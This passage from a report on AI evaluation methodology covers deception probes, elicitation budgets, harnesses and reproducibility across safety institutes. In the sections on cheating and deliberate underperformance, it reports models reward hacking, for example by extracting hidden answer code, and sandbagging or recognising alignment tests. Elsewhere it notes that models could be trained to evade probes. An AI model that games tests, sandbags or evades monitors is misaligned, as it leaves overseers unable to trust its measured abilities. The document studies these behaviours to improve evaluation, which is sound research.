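where π is the share of replies that are deceptive, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. On a test set that is half deceptive, the same probe would be right in 99% of its alarms. To be right about half the time when one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, it would need a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

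A high AUC doesn't guarantee good detection at low false-alarm rates. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe with an AUC of 0.979 that caught 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate but only 18.9% at 1%.

The threshold itself depends on which honest replies the operator uses to set it. Suppose a probe's scores follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for plain factual answers, 1 for harmless fiction and 3 for lies. An operator who wants 1% false alarms gets different results with each kind of honest reply:

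| Replies used to set the threshold | False alarms on factual answers | False alarms on fiction | Lies detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | 1% | 9% | 75% |
| Fiction | 0.04% | 1% | 37% |

Two operators could both truthfully report a 1% false-alarm rate while one reports twice the detection rate of the other. Real differences can be larger. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) describes probes that detect unsafe prompts, using a threshold that gave 5% false alarms on one set of harmless prompts but 27% to 31% on another.

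Even a small coding choice can change a probe's measured detection rate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe detected at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. When Cooney and colleagues replicated the work, they found that the released code set the threshold so that 1% of individual tokens exceeded it, rather than 1% of whole replies. After they corrected this, detection on the role-play dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%, so the original threshold must have flagged more than 1% of the honest replies.

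An operator also needs enough honest cases to limit the false-alarm rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the minimum number for 95% confidence that this rate is at most α. If the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent honest cases, the chance that the true rate exceeds α is at most (1 − α)^m. Keeping this bound at or below 0.05 takes 59 cases for α = 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

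Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest task with ten independent checks has a 40% chance of raising at least one alarm. In one of Gao's tests on agents, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms per case gave 18.7% to 20.0%. Another monitor in the same test had an AUC of 0.92 but detected none of 38 cases at the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, although Gao considers 38 cases too few for a firm conclusion.

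### What a developer should disclose

Gao proposes that any claim about such a monitor should specify, among other things, what it detects, when it takes the score, what counts as one case and how the operator set the threshold. Since the prompts and the selection of probes matter so much for deception, a developer should disclose at least:

- the prompts, training examples and definition of deception, including whether role play counts;
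- the model version, layer, tokens, pooling rule and probe weights;
- how many probes the developer tried, and which data it used to choose between them;
- the results on each test dataset, including tests for likely confounders;
- the honest data behind the threshold, the number of independent cases, and the false-alarm rate on other honest data;
- whether the false-alarm rate applies to tokens, steps, replies or whole tasks;
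- how common the developer expects deception to be in use.

A developer who tries 50 prompt pairs and reports only the best can mislead readers without stating anything false. Another party that can run the model and has the probe's weights and scoring code could reset the threshold on its own honest data and see how much the detection rate changes. A linear probe has only a few thousand weights, so it is easy to share. But a developer may have good reason to share it only with an auditor, because anyone who has the probe could train a model to evade it.

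## Inference budgets, harnesses and elicitation effort in capability tests

In a dangerous-capability test, the operator gives the model a task, such as breaking into a test computer, and checks whether it succeeds, which does not require interpreting the model's activations. If the model succeeds without cheating, it has the ability. A failure is harder to interpret, because the operator may have written a poor prompt, left out a necessary tool or stopped the run too early.

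How reassuring a failure is depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability. Let q be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and s the probability that the test reveals it if the model has it. After a failed test, the probability that the model has the ability is

q(1 − s) / (1 − qs)

Suppose the probability that a model has a capability (q) is 30% before testing. If strong elicitation has a 90% chance of revealing the capability when it is present (s), then a failed test lowers the probability to 4%. With weak elicitation, where s is 30%, a failed test lowers it only to 23%.

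In practice, nobody knows how well a model would perform with the best possible elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can therefore establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but never upper bounds. They cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. When other researchers put the same model in a better harness, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

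### Prompts, tools and harnesses

| Lever | What the operator decides | How a weak choice can hide an ability |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Instructions and worked examples | The model misunderstands the task |
| Tools | Command line, code execution, web access | The model cannot act or check its work |
| Control loop | How the model plans, acts and retries | One failed command ends the run |
| Context management | What the model keeps from earlier steps | The model repeats what it has already tried |
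| Attempts and feedback | Number of attempts, and whether the model learns that an answer was wrong | An unlucky first attempt counts as inability |
| Token budget | When the run stops | The run ends before the model finishes |
| Fine-tuning | Whether to train the model on the task first | The model refuses or holds back |

Context management matters most in long tasks, which can involve more text than a model can process at once. One remedy is compaction, in which the model replaces its earlier steps with a summary. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated computer networks when the harness used compaction. A test without it would have understated what the model could do.

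A more elaborate harness does not always help. In February 2026, METR (2026) compared two of its own simple harnesses, ReAct and Triframe, with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. ReAct lets the model act, see the result and repeat. Triframe has copies of the model propose several actions and rate them, then carries out the best one. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in about half of the resamples (50.7%) for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% for GPT-5.

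METR points out that people mostly use the commercial harnesses interactively. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help to a nonexistent user. The comparison covers only two models, and METR thinks better prompting could have moderately improved the commercial harnesses. But the comparison does suggest that newer models depend less on the harness than GPT-4 Turbo did, at least for software tasks. Barnett and Thiergart had thought this might happen.

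Simple faults can also cause an operator to mark correct answers wrong. When METR read the transcripts of tasks on which the commercial harnesses scored unexpectedly low, it found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. An operator who looked only at the scores would have blamed the model or the harness.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organization normally chooses a harness. It tries the model on a small development set of tasks, fixes spurious failures, and then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. Keeping the sets separate prevents the score inflation that comes from selecting the best of many probes.

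### Repeated attempts

If a model has a probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, the probability that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. A test that allows one attempt would give a success rate of 5%, which understates what an attacker who can retry could achieve.

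The formula applies to one task at a time, and using it on an average over many tasks gives too high an answer. Suppose the model solves half the tasks 10% of the time and never solves the other half. The average is still 5%, but with 20 attempts at each task it solves only about 44% of them. Real results are similarly uneven. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

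Repeated attempts are also useful only if somebody can recognise the successful one. A hacker knows at once whether an attack has worked, but a person who asks for expert advice may not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit answers up to 999 times and, in one condition, told them whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, resubmission added 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Even without feedback, a question counted as solved if any submission was right. An operator should therefore give such feedback only if a real user would have some equivalent, such as code that runs or a proof that a computer can check.

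Whether an attacker would make many attempts depends on what the attempts cost. Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In AISI's hacking tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost around $10, so a 5% success rate would mean $200 per success. As the token limit rises, the cost per success first falls, because more runs succeed, and then rises, because the extra tokens go to runs that will fail anyway. The limit with the lowest cost per success is a sensible budget for estimating what an attack would cost, but a model may still solve harder tasks with more tokens.

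### Token budgets and capability curves

AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. The effect on hacking tasks was larger. AISI reports it as a change in the 80% time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models tested, which date from spring 2026 or earlier, the estimated horizon rose from about two hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million.

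The budget also changed the apparent speed of progress. Over the previous year, the fitted trend in the time horizon was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of four months, for example, to two and a half. The trend depends on the budget because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. A 14-hour horizon is therefore extrapolated beyond the longest task.

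A small token budget shortens the estimated horizon because it cuts off the longest tasks first. Across the hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, AISI found that the tokens a model needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a human needs, or slightly more slowly. A task that takes a person a minute needs thousands of tokens, and one that takes an hour needs millions. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

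Much of this evidence comes from a study by McFadyen and colleagues, which shows how much the gains vary. They ran six models on five benchmarks outside hacking, with five runs per task in each feedback condition, all using the same simple harness with compaction. They compared each benchmark's usual published budget with a larger one, and one long run with ten shorter runs that together had the same budget.

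| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget (points) | Solved in one long run | Solved in ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 63% | 65% |
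| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 42% | 61% |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50% | 78% |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks are compatible with AISI's figure of 25% because the starting points differ. AISI started from 1 million tokens, while the table starts from the upper end of published practice, which is many times higher. Someone could therefore quote AISI's figure to show that budgets matter, or the table's figures to defend current practice. METR's results are consistent with the table, since quadrupling the budget for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon.

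Scores plateaued most clearly on HealthBench, where every model levelled off within the usual budget. But that was true only of a single long run. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same budget among ten runs, the share of conversations in which at least one answer passed their threshold rose from 50% to 78%. That gain is useful only if somebody can pick out the best answer, which a patient probably could not do.

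Splitting the token budget across several runs can also lower scores. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short runs than with a single long run, because each short run had too few tokens to make progress.

### Lower bounds and plateaus

When a run stops at the token limit, the operator does not know whether the model would have solved the task with more tokens. If many runs succeed shortly before the limit, others would probably have succeeded shortly after it, so the score is only a lower bound.

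In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% of the time at 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, the model would reach 35% at 100 million tokens and 41% at 200 million. The test results alone cannot show where the rise would end.

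To decide whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues measure its slope over the last doubling:

slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

Under one criterion, a curve has reached a plateau when its slope is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, which means the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. For a curve based on 100 tasks with five runs each, 0.3 points is one and a half runs out of 500. The FrontierMath curve is based on only 12 tasks, so with five runs each, a single late success adds 1.7 points. One lucky run can therefore decide whether the curve counts as flat, and an operator who relies on a plateau should report its uncertainty.

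A curve can also flatten because of the harness. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when the model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. When the model received no feedback on its answers, at least 92% of runs on four of the five benchmarks ended this way, before using all their tokens. A harness that prompted the model to try a new approach might have raised the plateau.

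*Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post by METR researchers on the blog joelbkr, describes a benchmark that gives agents ten hours to improve a language model. Several agents stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher. The researchers had expected performance on METR's machine learning tasks to level off as they added attempts, but it kept rising.

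### Cheating and inflated scores

Strong elicitation gives a lower bound on capability only if the successes are genuine. A model can score highly by reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the test rather than doing the task. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR's first results for GPT-5.4 implied a time horizon of about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about six hours after human reviewers identified the reward-hacked successes and METR excluded them.

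GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its ReAct harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates of the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

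Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, of which four succeed honestly, three involve cheating and three fail. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the operator discards the cheating attempts and 70% if they count as successes. METR normally counts cheating as failure. This avoids giving the model undeserved credit but may understate its danger, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids assuming that it couldn't, but left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the 71-hour figure ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

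METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI, it concluded that the model was not far ahead of others. It also noted that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another operator might find a different rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that METR was finding these capabilities harder to measure as they grew.

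### Fine-tuning and hidden abilities

A model may be able to do a task and still refuse it or hold back. If better prompts do not help, an operator with enough access can fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of the task. To test how well this works, researchers build models with deliberately hidden abilities. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues used password-locked models, which perform well only if the prompt contains a secret password. The operator tries to recover the ability without the password and compares the result with the model's full performance when given the password.

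The evidence for fine-tuning is good but uneven. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested 11 password-locked models and found that fine-tuning was the most reliable of the methods that change a model's weights. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports much weaker results on two locked Mistral models. It also tested two models whose abilities researchers had hidden by circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts the activations behind an ability. The table gives the accuracy each method recovered.

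| Method | Password-locked, base model | Password-locked, chat model | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
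| The study's own method | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

Five examples in the prompt recovered far more ability from the password-locked models than fine-tuning did, although fine-tuning is usually considered the stronger method. On the circuit-broken base model, fine-tuning recovered more. Fine-tuning results also varied between repeated trials, with a standard deviation of up to 17 points. An operator who tried only one method, even a sophisticated one, could miss most of an ability that a simple prompt would reveal.

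Fine-tuning can also inflate a test result by teaching the model something new. An operator can check for this by giving the same training to a similar model that is known to lack the ability. If that model improves just as much, the training probably taught the skill instead of revealing it. Barnett and Thiergart raise a more basic limit. Operators can fine-tune only on tasks for which they have good examples, so they cannot fine-tune a model on a type of attack that no human has discovered.

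### Deliberate underperformance

A model sandbags when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The locked models are an imperfect substitute for sandbagging models because researchers trained them to underperform in a fixed way. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that training recovered hidden abilities in such models, but warns that abilities could be harder to elicit from a model that underperforms for its own reasons. The study used one team of investigators and ten models, too few to estimate how often its methods would detect sandbagging.

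Operators also give a model a reason to sandbag and see whether its score drops. OpenAI's playbook describes a test of GPT-5.5 by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models. Apollo made the model aware that a high score might lead to the removal of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly, which shows that it did not respond to this incentive. But in 52% of these samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none of the samples without the incentive. A model that recognises such a test could behave well for that reason.

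A developer can also search the transcripts of ordinary capability tests. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) recounts in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic had a language model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging or refusals. If a check of that size finds no cases, the rate of recognisable sandbagging is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The check cannot detect sandbagging that leaves no trace in the transcript, but Anthropic argues that a model that sandbagged would be unlikely never to mention it. Mowshowitz doubts that this will stay true as models become more capable, and his doubt seems justified, since the check would then fail in the most dangerous cases.

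### How much effort is enough

Since no operator can try everything, there has to be some standard for stopping. Three are in use, and each supports a different claim.

OpenAI's standard for testing what a model can do is to use the strongest credible setup, including the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use. OpenAI asks evaluators of its own models to try at least Codex. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) goes further, arguing that people should help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a test meant to keep out bots. Expense limits this approach to a few tasks. The study's own experiment, on building an iPhone app, cost about $1,000, and an experiment in which Anthropic's model wrote a compiler cost about $20,000. Success under this standard shows that the model has the ability, while failure is the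 best available evidence, though not proof, that the model lacks it.

To claim that criminals could not misuse a model, an operator has to find only the abilities that attackers could elicit. Barnett and Thiergart accept this, provided that the operator is better at elicitation than the attackers. An operator can gain an advantage by testing a version without safety training or by fine-tuning the model, but loses much of it if the weights leak or the developer publishes them. The operator also has to assume a realistic attacker. Someone with $1,000 could buy 100 attempts at $10 each, which gives a 63% chance of at least one success if each attempt has a 1% chance. Such a claim goes out of date as tokens become cheaper. It also does not cover a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that neither attackers nor evaluators know how to elicit.

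The third standard is a fixed setup, such as AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens. It suits comparisons between models and over time, but if the setup changes, earlier results are no longer directly comparable. METR (2026) therefore re-estimated the time horizons of earlier models after it expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and moved to new software. It attributed most of the changes in the estimates to the new tasks and random variation, and only a small share to the software.

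The choice of a fixed setup can affect the results. AISI measured a steeper trend at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at equal budgets over a wide range. Even then, the comparison does not support a claim that a model is below a danger threshold.

Readers often cannot tell which standard a result meets. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined academic papers that test language models. Among the full texts on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% stated whether this ability was switched on. They estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested. When a paper reports a failure without these details, the result may come from a low-budget configuration that no serious attacker would use.

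One set of long runs could in principle serve all three standards, because an operator can look up how many tasks the model had solved at any smaller budget. METR has used this method as a check, but it can understate the score at the smaller budget. METR's agents receive messages about how many tokens they have left, and may submit whatever they have when they are running out. A long run cut off at 2 million tokens can therefore give a lower score than a run with a stated limit of 2 million from the start. AISI is working on how to forecast the result of a large-budget run from smaller ones, and how to determine the smallest budget at which a test is informative.

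## Reproducing a result in another laboratory

Suppose a developer reports that its model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and an auditor wants to check this. The auditor could rerun the developer's code, write new code from the description of the method, or test the underlying claim under a different but equally defensible specification. People call all three reproduction, but they can reveal different problems.

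| What the auditor does | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the same code | Invented or miscopied numbers, chance variation | Mistakes in the code |
| Repeats the method with new code | Bugs and undocumented settings | A conclusion that holds only for these settings |
| Uses another defensible specification | A conclusion that depends on the settings | Errors common to both setups |

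*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls it "results reproducibility" when new code gives statistically similar values, and "inferential reproducibility" when different setups lead to similar conclusions.

How much an auditor has to do depends on the claim. A rerun is enough to confirm that a model scored 20% in one particular setup, but to support the claim that the model is not a capable hacker, the auditor has to try other setups. A rerun is still a sensible first step, because if it reproduces the original score, the auditor can rule out a reporting error when a new setup gives a different result. But a rerun repeats any mistake in the code. Anyone who reran the released code for the deception probe with the misplaced threshold would have got the same inflated detection rate.

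Laboratories rarely try to reproduce each other's safety results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that AI researchers have little incentive to refute published results, and argues that several teams should routinely try to overturn any safety claim. According to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), the lack of checking is worst for the most important claims, since outsiders can check a benchmark score more easily than a claim that a model is safe enough.

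AI agents may make results easier to reproduce. *Mechanist* (2026) describes an agent system that reproduced 16 interpretability papers. Human reviewers gave it 92.2% for carrying out experiments, 83.3% for designing them, and 67.4% overall on safety papers. Design includes choosing settings, so the agents were weaker at the part that most needs an expert.

### The 2024 pilot

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, to see how well their results agreed. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports the outcome.

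On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Their scores still differed by more than five percentage points. They shared code and output logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to differences in how their code extracted the final answer from the model's text and in the limits they had set on the length of its reasoning. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the UK's 94.8% and the US's 96.4%.

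The disagreement on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, had no such fix. The institutes scored it by F1, which combines precision and recall. The UK gave basic instructions without examples and got 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The US asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time on detailed instructions and got 82.7. None of these scores was a mistake, but if a policy had set a threshold at 80, only the US would have reported that the model crossed it.

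The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science now recommends that evaluators always keep the scoring the same, but let prompts and other settings vary when the aim is to find each model's best performance. Using the same scoring would prevent disagreements over how to extract an answer, but one institute could still put more effort into its prompts than another.

### Varying the settings of a hacking test

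The network held its second exercise in February 2025 and moved on to agents in its third, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two open models, anonymised as Model E and Model F, on the 79 tasks of the Intercode benchmark and the 40 harder tasks of Cybench. At baseline, each model had ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, a temperature of 0.7, and tools for running Python and shell commands. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

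When the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15 on Intercode, Model E made 142% more distinct tool calls, but its average score fell by 39%. Model F's success rate hardly changed, likely because other settings restricted it to the 64 most probable tokens at each step and cut off the least probable 5%. Model E had no such restrictions. The effect of temperature therefore seems to depend on settings that the institutes did not vary.

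The exercise's list of key findings swaps the two models and states that Model F got worse. AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a shorter summary, repeats the error. An operator who relied on either summary would worry about the wrong model.

The researchers used completed runs to calculate how many would have succeeded under smaller token limits. Success levelled off before 1 million tokens. Doubling Model E's limit of 2.5 million tokens added almost no successes, even though the model had reached that limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. In 55% of its runs, Model E repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next, so it used the extra tokens mostly to repeat itself.

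This plateau is consistent with AISI's later finding that larger budgets raise success rates on hacking tasks, because a plateau depends on the combination of model, harness and tasks. Models E and F solved only about a tenth of Cybench and made poor use of long runs, while newer models can keep making progress. AISI warns in its summary that the result may not hold for more capable models. One recommendation from the exercise is to find the plateau on a comparable model before testing, but this may not be possible for the most capable new model.

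### Why repeated attempts stop helping

Uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts per task and then levelled off. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If the tasks are a sample from a larger class, the standard error of the average score is

standard error = √((B + W/k) / N)

where N is the number of tasks, k the number of attempts at each, B the variance between the tasks' true success rates and W the average variance between attempts at the same task. With 79 tasks, B = 0.15 and W = 0.10, the standard error is 5.6 percentage points for one attempt, 4.6 for five and 4.5 for ten. However many attempts the operator adds, it stays above 4.3. Reducing it further takes more tasks.

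An average can be stable even when the results on individual tasks are not. Model E solved 49% of the Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, and Model F did the same on 57%. If a model solves a task half the time, two laboratories that each try it once will disagree half the time without either making a mistake. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. An auditor worried about a particular dangerous task therefore needs many attempts at it, even if five are enough for the benchmark average.

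### Tools, prompts and faulty tasks

When the institutes removed the Python tool, the models ran Python through the shell instead. A statistical analysis of all the variations found that removing the tool had no significant effect on success, but token use on Intercode rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. The generous token limit may have hidden how much the tool mattered, since a model that needs many more tokens is more likely to run out under a tight limit. Testing one setting at a time cannot detect this interaction between the tool and the token limit.

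The two alternative prompts had no significant effect either, although Model E's success rate on Intercode fell from 67.5% to 62.0% with one and 62.8% with the other. The confidence intervals were wide, and the SQuAD results are a good reason not to conclude that prompts hardly matter.

The transcripts also showed that some tasks were faulty. The instructions for one Intercode task referred to encrypt.txt when the file was named encrypt.py, and Seah and colleagues found that this error caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of an environment fault in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's, although a capable enough model could have worked around many of these faults. Laboratories that use the same copy of the benchmark all have the wrong file name, so their scores can agree and still be too low.

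### Disagreement between graders

The exercise's other strand tested whether agents would help with fraud or leak sensitive information. It used 156 tasks in each of nine languages and compared two language-model judges with human graders. One judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of runs, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. AISI gives averages of about 23% and 28%.

These figures are worse than they look. The humans passed an average of about 46% of one agent's runs and 23% of the other's, so a grader that failed every run without reading it would have disagreed with them on only about 35% of runs.

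The judges were more lenient than the humans in most languages. When an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, for example, the humans failed it for partial compliance, while some judges passed it because it had not finished. Leniency makes a model look safer than it is. If the true pass rate is π, and a judge passes a share a of the safe runs and a share b of the unsafe ones, then

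reported pass rate = πa + (1 − π)b

With π = 40%, a = 95% and b = 25%, the judge reports 53%. An operator can estimate a and b by having people grade a sample, then solve for π. This works only if the graders agree on what is safe, and in this exercise they sometimes didn't. For instance, they had to decide whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

### The Singapore–Korea test

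In June 2026, the Singapore and Korean institutes reported a more direct test of reproducibility. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) describes 12 office and customer service scenarios in which an agent had to complete a task without exposing sensitive information. Both institutes tested the same three agent models on the same scenarios, with the same judge and criteria, but each built its own testing software. The table gives the share of runs that met every criterion on the six scenarios Singapore designed, with 60 runs per model at each institute (59 for one of Korea's safety figures).

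| Model | Fully correct, Singapore | Fully correct, Korea | Fully safe, Singapore | Fully safe, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38.3% | 41.7% | 51.7% | 56.7% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 100% | 98.3% |
| C | 50.0% | 43.3% | 55.0% | 47.5% |

Model B had the highest completion rate on these tasks in Singapore (58.3%) and the lowest in Korea (35.0%). Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large with this many runs, although it was the largest gap among six such comparisons in the study. The gap on individual criteria was much smaller, at 91.3% against 85.6%. A run fails if it misses a single criterion, so small differences between two pipelines can become large differences in the completion rate.

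Both institutes found that Model B was the safest. Auditors should look for this kind of agreement, because the result stayed the same when the operator and software changed.

The institutes' pipelines differed in several ways, including how a simulated user talked to the agent and when a run had to stop. The study did not isolate which difference mattered. One clue is that Korea's runs more often ended before the agent reached a step where it could leak anything. For Model A on these scenarios, 12.8% of the safety criteria went untested for this reason in Korea, against 2.1% in Singapore. A laboratory that counted those cases as safe would give the agent a higher safety score for failing to complete its task.

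The judge did much better here than in the earlier exercise. People who checked a tenth of the runs agreed with it on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. Most criteria were factual yes-or-no questions, such as whether any email disclosed an API key, which probably helped. But a run had about 11 criteria on average, and the checkers agreed with the judge on every criterion in only 91.7% of Singapore's runs. If the disagreements in Korea's runs were spread at random, the equivalent figure there would be about 60%.

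### Calibration and stability

An operator can calibrate a procedure by first running it on a system where the answer is known, as Hitchcock and Hoogland did with deep linear networks. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) applies this idea to SimpleAudit, a tool that scores a model's safety from 0 to 100. The tool had to distinguish safe models from "abliterated" ones, whose refusals had been removed. This calibration exposes settings that cannot detect even a large difference, but it doesn't show that the tool can detect a small one or that it works on models with other kinds of faults.

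As an easier check, the International Network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large discrepancy. This can reveal a faulty copy of the model, but it also makes the evaluation less independent, because an evaluator may debug only until the scores match.

Stability metrics describe how much a result varies when the operator repeats the measurement or changes a setting. In the SimpleAudit study, the score from a single run was typically 8.3 points away from the average of ten runs, while the average of nine runs was only 0.9 points away. The study's conclusion that ten runs bring the score within about one point is too optimistic, because the nine runs were among the ten, so the two averages were bound to be close. The average of nine new, independent runs would typically miss the long-run average by about 3 points (8.3/√9 ≈ 2.8). That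 is accurate enough to detect a 20-point difference between two models, but not a 5-point difference.

Even a correctly calculated stability metric measures reliability, not validity.

### Pre-registration and specification curves

Pre-registration means writing down the goals, methods and analysis before collecting the results. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol for AI evaluations in which the evaluator registers a plan, runs the tests and then documents every departure from the plan. They compare developers to drug companies, which had an incentive to hide unfavourable trials until regulators required them to register their plans. They note that developers' published model reports seldom explain why a benchmark was included or whether the developer tried others.

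Registering a plan makes it harder to drop a bad result or choose a flattering metric afterwards, but it doesn't improve a poor plan. Registration is also weaker when a developer runs the measurement itself, because it can test its model privately and then register the plan that gave the best result. An outside evaluator who registers before receiving the model can't do this.

The operator has to learn what works during elicitation, but can still register the search procedure in advance and keep some of the tasks for the end. The International Network suggests using two to five tasks for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and the remaining 20% to 30% for the reported score. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb. On a small benchmark such as Cybench, they would leave only 8 to 12 tasks for the final score, each worth between 8 and 13 percentage points.

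A specification curve plots every result of a multiverse analysis from lowest to highest and marks which settings produced each one. Readers can then see whether the conclusion depends on a particular choice, which they can't see from a single registered plan. In the 2024 pilot, the institutes found that a range of scores across prompting strategies described the model better than any one score.

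Cost is the main obstacle for agent tests. Four settings with three options each make 81 specifications. With 40 tasks and five attempts per task, that is 16,200 runs, or $162,000 at $10 per run. An operator who varies one setting at a time needs only nine specifications but will miss interactions, such as a possible one between tools and the token limit. The curve also depends on who decides which specifications are defensible, a weakness it shares with Mahale's filability criterion.

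### Checklists, logs and elicitation protocols

Reporting checklists make it possible for another laboratory to repeat a measurement independently. Carro and colleagues cite a review in which 17 of 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the published results. The International Network asks evaluators to record the model version, the company hosting it, the exact version of the code, the prompts and the scoring rules. The company matters because different hosts can run the same model at different numerical precision or with different limits on input length. Some randomness remains even with the temperature set to zero, partly because the host may process requests in different batches.

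A checklist covers only the settings that somebody thought to include, and filling it in afterwards can make a careless evaluation look rigorous. In the 2024 pilot, the institutes had documented their choices, but they needed one another's code and logs to find out why their GSM8K scores differed.

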